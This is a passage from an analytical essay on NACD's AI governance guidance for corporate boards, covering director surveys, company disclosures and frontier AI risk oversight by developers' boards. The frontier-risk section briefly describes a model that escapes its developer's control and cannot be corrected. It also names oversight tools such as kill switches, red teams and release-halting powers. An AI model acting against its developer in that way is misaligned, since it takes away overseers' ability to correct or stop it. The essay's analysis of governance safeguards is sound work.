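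Investors such as JP Morgan still have to decide how to vote their clients' shares, and they can vote against a director over AI. But a board that could once learn what most investors expected by reading two policies may soon have to ask its largest shareholders one by one.

### What directors report

NACD surveys directors of listed companies every year. In its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), NACD asked what boards had done to oversee AI. The 146 people who answered could choose more than one activity.

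| Activity | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% | 91 |
| Asked management how AI could affect workforce needs | 53% | 77 |
| Requested updates on data governance | 53% | 77 |
| Set aside time in committee meetings | 49% | 72 |
| Assessed the risks of AI | 49% | 72 |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% | 53 |
| Put AI oversight into committee charters | 27% | 40 |
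| Audited where the company uses AI | 23% | 33 |
| Re-evaluated corporate strategy in light of AI | 23% | 33 |
| Set up an AI education plan for directors | 18% | 26 |
| Approved an annual budget for AI projects | 9% | 13 |
| Set metrics for management's reports | 6% | 9 |
| Set up a technology committee to oversee AI | 6% | 9 |

Boards had mostly taken steps that require only time and discussion. Far fewer had made lasting changes, such as revising a charter or choosing metrics. NACD similarly concludes in its summary that boards' focus on AI has improved while governance practices lag. NACD's 2023 checklist begins with finding out where the company uses AI, but 72 respondents said their boards had assessed AI's risks and only 33 reported an audit of its uses. At least 39 boards therefore assessed the risks without an audit, and some of them may have missed tools they did not know about.

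The 2025 guide by Sandlin and colleagues gives slightly different percentages, based on 211 respondents. NACD (2025) reported more than 200 respondents in total, so 211 may be the whole sample and 146 the number who answered this question. The differences in the percentages are too small to change the overall finding.

A bigger problem is that the respondents were NACD members who chose to take part. Directors who join such a body and fill in its surveys are probably more interested in governance than most, so the true figures for all American boards could well be lower. The sample is also small enough that, even if NACD had picked the 146 respondents at random, the 62% could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction.

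NACD repeated the survey in 2026 but reserves most of the results for members. The *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) had 192 respondents, of whom 92% were independent directors. Of those who gave their company's revenue, 70% put it at $1 billion or more. The one public finding on AI is that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI, other emerging technologies and the resulting workforce changes would affect the company's talent strategy and ability to carry out its plans. In 2025, 53% had asked management about AI and workforce needs. The difference does not show a decline, because asking management a question is easier than carrying out a review.

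The accounting firm PwC surveyed about 600 directors of US listed companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026). Asked to name up to three skills their board needed to strengthen, 71% chose AI, more than twice the share for any other skill. The AI risks that concerned them most were cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property (69%), followed by large investments without clear returns (44%) and reliance on AI that weakens human judgement (35%).

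These are opinions about what boards lack, so they cannot confirm NACD's figures on what boards have done. They do suggest that NACD's advice on education remains relevant. In PwC's survey a year earlier, nearly two in five directors said their boards had not received enough education on AI, according to CIO Dive. But only 27% of directors in 2026 rated specialised expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, as very important in choosing a new director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. NACD might object to this less than expected, given its warnings about the lone expert. If boards do not recruit for AI skills, however, their existing directors will have to learn them.

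Small differences in survey wording can also make boards seem much more or less active. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), based on a global survey of 772 board members and executives, sounds much less encouraging than NACD's 62%. The two figures are compatible because a board that discussed AI once last year has set aside time for it, even though it did not discuss it at every meeting. Protiviti, a consulting firm, adds that organisations whose boards regularly discuss AI report higher returns on it. Boards may spend more time on AI when it is going well, so this does not show that the discussions raise returns.

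### What companies disclose

Company filings, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. Wenger reports that Glass Lewis reviewed the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies, and found that 54% disclosed that the board or one of its committees oversees AI. Of these, 63% gave the job to a particular committee, most often audit or technology, and the rest left it with the full board. Of the whole group, 45% had an AI policy or a clear description of the principles that govern their use of AI, and 28% disclosed both this and board oversight.

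So 29% of the companies disclosed neither board oversight of AI nor an AI policy. Companies that disclosed board oversight were more likely to disclose a policy, at about 52% compared with about 37% of the rest. Still, nearly half of the companies with disclosed board oversight disclosed no policy.

Wenger's three examples show how much companies' disclosures can differ. Meta named its privacy and product compliance committee as responsible for AI but said nothing in its proxy statement about directors' AI skills or education. Meta was a member of the Data & Trust Alliance, NACD's partner, in 2023, so a connection to NACD's guidance evidently does not guarantee full disclosure. Citigroup assigned oversight of generative AI to its technology committee and said that it trains directors on AI. Lockheed Martin kept primary responsibility with the full board, assigned parts of the work to three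 committees and identified directors with AI expertise.

Lockheed also received no shareholder proposals on AI, while Meta received several. Wenger suggests that Lockheed's disclosures and contact with investors may have prevented such proposals. This is possible, but Meta runs social networks used by billions of people and would probably attract more proposals whatever it disclosed.

A company's filings can overstate or understate how much its board oversees AI. The company may assign AI to a committee that barely discusses it, or its proxy statement may omit careful work by the board. Companies also have an incentive to describe their oversight favorably, now that investors are looking for it.

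In August 2026 Glass Lewis updated some of these figures for the Russell 1000, an index of large and medium-sized US companies. Castro and colleagues found AI policies at about 21% of the companies in the index that had held their annual meetings by June, up from about 15% in 2025. Wenger's figure of 45% is higher because it covers the S&P 100, which contains only the largest companies, and these tend to have more policies of every kind. Nearly nine in ten Russell 1000 companies disclosed board oversight of cybersecurity, a subject boards have had much longer to get used to.

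Progress in Europe has been faster. About seven in ten large European companies now have board oversight of AI, significantly more than in the previous year. More than half of those in continental Europe have an AI policy, up from around one in five in 2025. In the UK, more than four in ten have one.

### Whether NACD caused the change

NACD has clearly reached the people who advise boards, since firms such as KPMG and Sidley Austin helped with its 2024 toolkit. If those firms cite NACD, they are partly citing their own work. Investors may rely on it less. None of the 17 footnotes in Wenger's article refers to NACD; they refer to Glass Lewis's surveys, company filings, news reports, a Stanford report and an SEC advisory committee. A law firm's citation shows only that a lawyer found the guidance useful, and the firm's clients may never act on it.

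The surveys show that some boards have adopted practices NACD recommends. NACD's guide with the four pillars cannot have influenced the 2025 survey results, because NACD published them in July, two months before the guide. Any influence NACD had on those results must have come from its 2023 primer, its 2024 report or its other services. The 2024 report recommended that boards obtain clear metrics on technology, and nine months later 6% of respondents said their boards had set metrics for management's reports on AI. Either the recommendation had little effect or boards needed more time.

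The practices that did spread also have several other explanations, the most obvious being that AI itself became more widespread. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. A board whose company has told investors that AI could harm the business has reason to discuss AI even without NACD's guidance. Investors were also asking for oversight over the same period, and in December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI.

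AI policies have spread faster among large companies in continental Europe than in the Russell 1000, even though NACD is an American organisation. The EU's AI Act and pressure from European investors are likely reasons. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain companies of different sizes, but it also shows that boards can move quickly on AI without much help from NACD.

A board's practices can match NACD's recommendations exactly without having come from NACD. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) divides oversight of AI among the three standing committees in almost the same way as Sandlin and colleagues. A board with this arrangement could have learned it from NACD, its accountant or its lawyer, or worked it out from what each committee already did. Some changes in board practice are also very slow. PwC reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards now have a technology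 committee, up from 15% in 2021, two years before NACD's primer.

NACD has probably had some influence, mostly on its own members and on the details of what they do. A director who has already decided to raise AI with the board will find the checklist and the list of red flags useful, and may ask better questions. But NACD is unlikely to be the reason that most of the 91 respondents' boards set aside time for AI. The influence of the other frameworks is also hard to establish, because NACD's survey question doesn't distinguish between boards that adopted NIST's framework, the Forum's or one of their own. The 36% therefore cannot be credited to any of them.

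To measure NACD's effect properly, a researcher would need to compare boards that received its guidance with similar boards that did not, before and after the guidance was given. NACD could help because it knows which directors have taken its AI courses and when. Listed companies generally publish their committee charters, so the researcher could check whether boards added AI to them soon after a director finished a course, and whether similar boards whose directors had not taken one did so just as quickly.

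## Whether NACD's guidance neglects frontier AI risks

A badly designed AI agent could cost the hypothetical home insurer's customers a lot of money, but it would not endanger the wider public. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack thousands of computer networks, or if their developers lost control of them. The criticism of NACD is that its guidance treats AI as a business tool whose failures hurt the company, and gives boards no method for overseeing a model that could severely harm outsiders.

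No prominent critic seems to have accused NACD by name of neglecting frontier AI risks. An online article, *What the NACD AI Governance Framework Gets Right*, does name NACD, but its complaint is that guidance that has to suit both a very large bank and a firm of 200 people will be too generic. The charge of neglect therefore rests mainly on the contents of NACD's own texts.

### What NACD's texts contain

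The 2023 primer comes closer to addressing frontier AI risks than its list of six risks suggests. In it, NACD warns that AI in critical systems can create new vulnerabilities if it has "insufficient human oversight", and wants companies to reduce harm to all stakeholders as far as possible. It also mentions impact assessments before and during a model's development, and periodic audits to check that the model remains safe. Read broadly, this advice covers even a pandemic started with a chatbot's instructions. But a board would not learn from it which severe harms to consider, what evidence to ask for or when to stop a project. The warning about oversight also seems to concern ordinary failures, such as a payment system that breaks down while nobody is watching. Losing control of a frontier model is a different problem, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer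 cannot correct it.

NACD's primer also cites the commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, which included testing their models for biological and cyber risks before release. NACD uses the commitments only as an example of a voluntary approach to regulation and does not discuss the tests.

The 2025 guide is more commercial. Sandlin and colleagues want directors to see AI as "a tool for creating business value", and they suggest that management assess AI risks in economic terms. They mention one economy-wide danger, a broad fall in demand for labour, but their advice on it is about keeping the company supplied with talent. They do not discuss weapons or loss of control. The omission is harder to excuse than the primer's, because by September 2025 several developers had been publishing test results for such risks for about two years.

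NACD's most relevant text is *AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), which it produced with the Internet Security Alliance as a supplement to its cybersecurity handbook. The supplement describes a seven-step programme for high-risk uses of AI, based on European rules. A company checks its data, monitors and tests the system, assesses the risks, documents its work, tells users about the system's limits and keeps a person able to correct it. The last step is a "kill switch" for a system that nobody can bring back within approved limits. The supplement also suggests asking whether the company has used red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

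These are useful steps, but they work best for a company that runs its own system. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) cannot switch off the copies others have downloaded. The supplement also asks whether management can mitigate or transfer a risk in line with the company's risk appetite. An insurer can cover the company's financial loss, but that does not prevent harm to the public.

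The one piece of advice NACD and the Internet Security Alliance give specifically to developers is that a purpose-built technology or product committee can help them oversee the details of AI governance. They do not explain what the committee should look for. Most of the contributors came from companies such as US Bank, AIG and United Airlines, which may explain why the supplement has much more on buying AI than on building it.

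The other frameworks cover these risks slightly better. NIST's Generative AI Profile covers information about weapons, and the Institute of Directors recommends asking about tripwires for weapon designs and giving the board a veto. NIST's main framework also calls for development to stop where the risks are unacceptable, although each company decides which risks those are. But the profile's 12 risks do not include loss of human control, and the Institute writes mainly for companies that use AI. The World Economic Forum's board toolkit predates today's frontier models. None of the four explains how a developer's board should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

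### Frontier AI as a threat to companies that use it

NACD has paid more attention to frontier AI since April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. In an article from the second quarter of that year, NACD reports that Mythos found more than 2,000 previously unknown flaws. Many companies used to install security updates on the day each month when Microsoft and others release them. NACD suggests that updates now need to be far more frequent, and advises companies to adopt always-on, AI-driven defences. It also advises directors to question management about its readiness for AI-enabled attacks and to keep a record of their oversight, partly because liability and insurance pressures are growing.

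Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. *What Corporate Boards Need to Know and Do About Anthropic's Mythos*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that boards should focus on whether management can repair the flaws that the model finds. If a model found 400 serious flaws in the home insurer's systems and staff could fix 20 a week, the repairs would take 20 weeks. Attackers with a similar model might find some of the same flaws in much less time, so the board would have to consider paying for more staff or shutting down some old systems.

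In June 2026 NACD surveyed 132 directors of listed companies about their boards' priorities, and in the results it described AI as a "cybersecurity threat multiplier". The new edition of its cyber handbook also includes a principle that goes beyond the individual company. NACD's *New Guide for Corporate Boards Addresses the Rising Stakes for Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) says boards should encourage "systemic resilience and collaboration", which makes sense because an attack on one supplier can spread to all its customers.

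NACD's public material does cover one of the main frontier AI risks, large-scale cyberattacks, but from the point of view of a company that might be attacked. It offers little help to directors of a company that trains frontier models, though NACD may go further in material it reserves for members.

### Whether boards should handle these risks at all

NACD has a reasonable defence. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so nearly all of its members presumably sit on the boards of other organisations. A retailer's directors can't do much about biological weapons, and a long chapter on them might distract from problems the retailer can fix. Governments are also better placed to limit severe public risks, because they can set the same rules for every developer. A developer that delays a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

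The law supports this defence to some extent, since directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. But the interests of a developer's shareholders can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. A delay would remove the risk but cost the company $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the public would want the delay. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $100 million. A board that considered only the value of the company's shares would release the model.

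Many of those shareholders would be unhappy with that decision. Large investment funds own shares in most listed companies, which protects them when one company fails but not when the whole economy is harmed. If a quarter of the $10 trillion in damage fell on other listed companies, investors who owned the whole market would face an expected loss of $2.5 billion, which is more than the delay would cost.

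This is a good reason for investors to want more caution, but directors are not legally required to act on it. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a suit in which the shareholder advocate James McRitchie argued that Meta's directors should protect the wider portfolios of diversified shareholders. The court held that directors owe their duties to investors as shareholders of that particular company. Directors still have wide discretion to delay a product. The Caremark duty probably requires a developer's board to monitor the safety of its models, since a disaster could destroy the business.

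The defence based on NACD's membership is only partly convincing. Alphabet and Meta develop advanced models and are listed companies with ordinary boards. NACD also does not need to rewrite its general guidance for a few companies, because a short supplement for developers, like the one on cybersecurity, would be enough. It would apply to few boards, but their decisions could affect far more people than those of most others.

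### How a developer's board could oversee frontier risks

NACD's primer already cites a paper that would be a good starting point for addressing frontier AI risks. When the primer suggests the Three Lines Model for organising AI governance, it cites Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) in a footnote. The paper applies the model to developers such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and is mainly concerned with harm to individuals, groups and society, and much less with lawsuits or reputational damage to a company. The primer adopts the model without this emphasis.

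In Schuett's version, a developer would divide the work as follows:

- First line: the researchers and product managers who lead AI projects manage the risks of those projects. Ultimate responsibility lies with a senior executive, preferably just one, because sharing it can leave nobody clearly in charge.
- Second line: risk, legal and compliance staff advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. A chief risk officer is accountable for the process.
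- Third line: internal auditors, who are independent of management, check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

The third line matters most to directors, who otherwise learn about risks mainly from the executives they oversee. NACD's 2025 guide warns against this kind of circular governance, and internal audit is one way to avoid it. For example, a research team might report that a new model gave no useful help to people trying to design a virus. The auditors could check whether the testers had enough skill and time, or have a red team repeat the test. They could also look for risks that no team is covering because each assumes another is responsible.

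In 2022 Schuett found no sign that the large technology companies or the smaller research labs had adopted the model. Most of the large companies had internal auditors, but the auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. The labs usually had no internal audit team. Some of this may have changed since.

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit on its own helps prevent and detect fraud. Critics say that risk staff can be too close to the people making the profits, that auditors often intervene too late, and that several layers of control can create a false sense of security. Schuett accepts that these problems are real but blames them mostly on poor implementation. This is plausible, although one could defend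 almost any management system the same way.

An organisation chart also does not show when a model is too dangerous. To determine this, a developer can set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. A model might reach a threshold, for example, if it raises the share of untrained people who can complete a risky laboratory task from 10% to 30%. The board should approve such thresholds before the developer trains the model, because once a finished model is ready to earn money, everyone involved has a reason to decide that 30% is acceptable.

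Someone must then have the power to halt a release. Most boards meet only a few times a year, so a developer could let its chief risk officer pause a release immediately and require the board's approval to resume. Schuett points out that a board can go further and replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety, but staff opposition can undermine this power. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. A narrower power to delay one model might be easier to use, because it does not force employees to choose between the board and the chief executive.

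External evaluators can test a model without worrying about their careers at the company. However, they may lack context, the company may not want to show them its most sensitive research, and an audit usually covers only one point in time. Schuett therefore recommends using them in addition to internal auditors. It would help if the evaluators reported directly to the board, since management could otherwise soften their findings.

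A developer's board would also need better indicators than the spending and adoption figures in NACD's 2025 guide. Schuett suggests counting incidents, the risks staff have identified and the employees trained. The count of identified risks can mislead, because a team that barely looks for risks will report very few. The board could also track how often management has released a model despite an objection from the risk staff.

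### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied heavily on developers' cooperation. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on frontier AI because he disliked part of the text and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. He later signed a version that, according to Fortune (2026), sets up a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This reliance on cooperation weakens the argument that boards can leave severe risks to the government, at least in the United States.

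The White House then gave boards an explicit role on 29 September 2026. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits. The accord has much in common with Schuett's proposal, which also combines management controls, internal audit, outside assurance and board oversight of all three.

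The accord's main weakness is that the companies enforce it themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to give it legal force. For now, a board that breaks its commitments may not be breaking the law, so the accord relies heavily on directors knowing what to ask.

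In November the accounting firm EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which encourages boards to oversee AI more actively. EY sells audits and advice on risk, so it stands to gain if companies want more of both, but directors of the companies that signed the accord do need such advice. NACD could offer it too, building on its existing texts, which already mention red teams, a kill switch and a committee for developers, and refer to Schuett.

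Shareholders could also pressure developers, for instance by proposing that a company publish its capability thresholds and explain who can halt a release. Such proposals are usually advisory, and at some companies they have almost no chance of passing. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. But if 20% of all votes were in favour, about half of the votes outside his control would have gone against management, and Meta's directors would have good reason to find out why.
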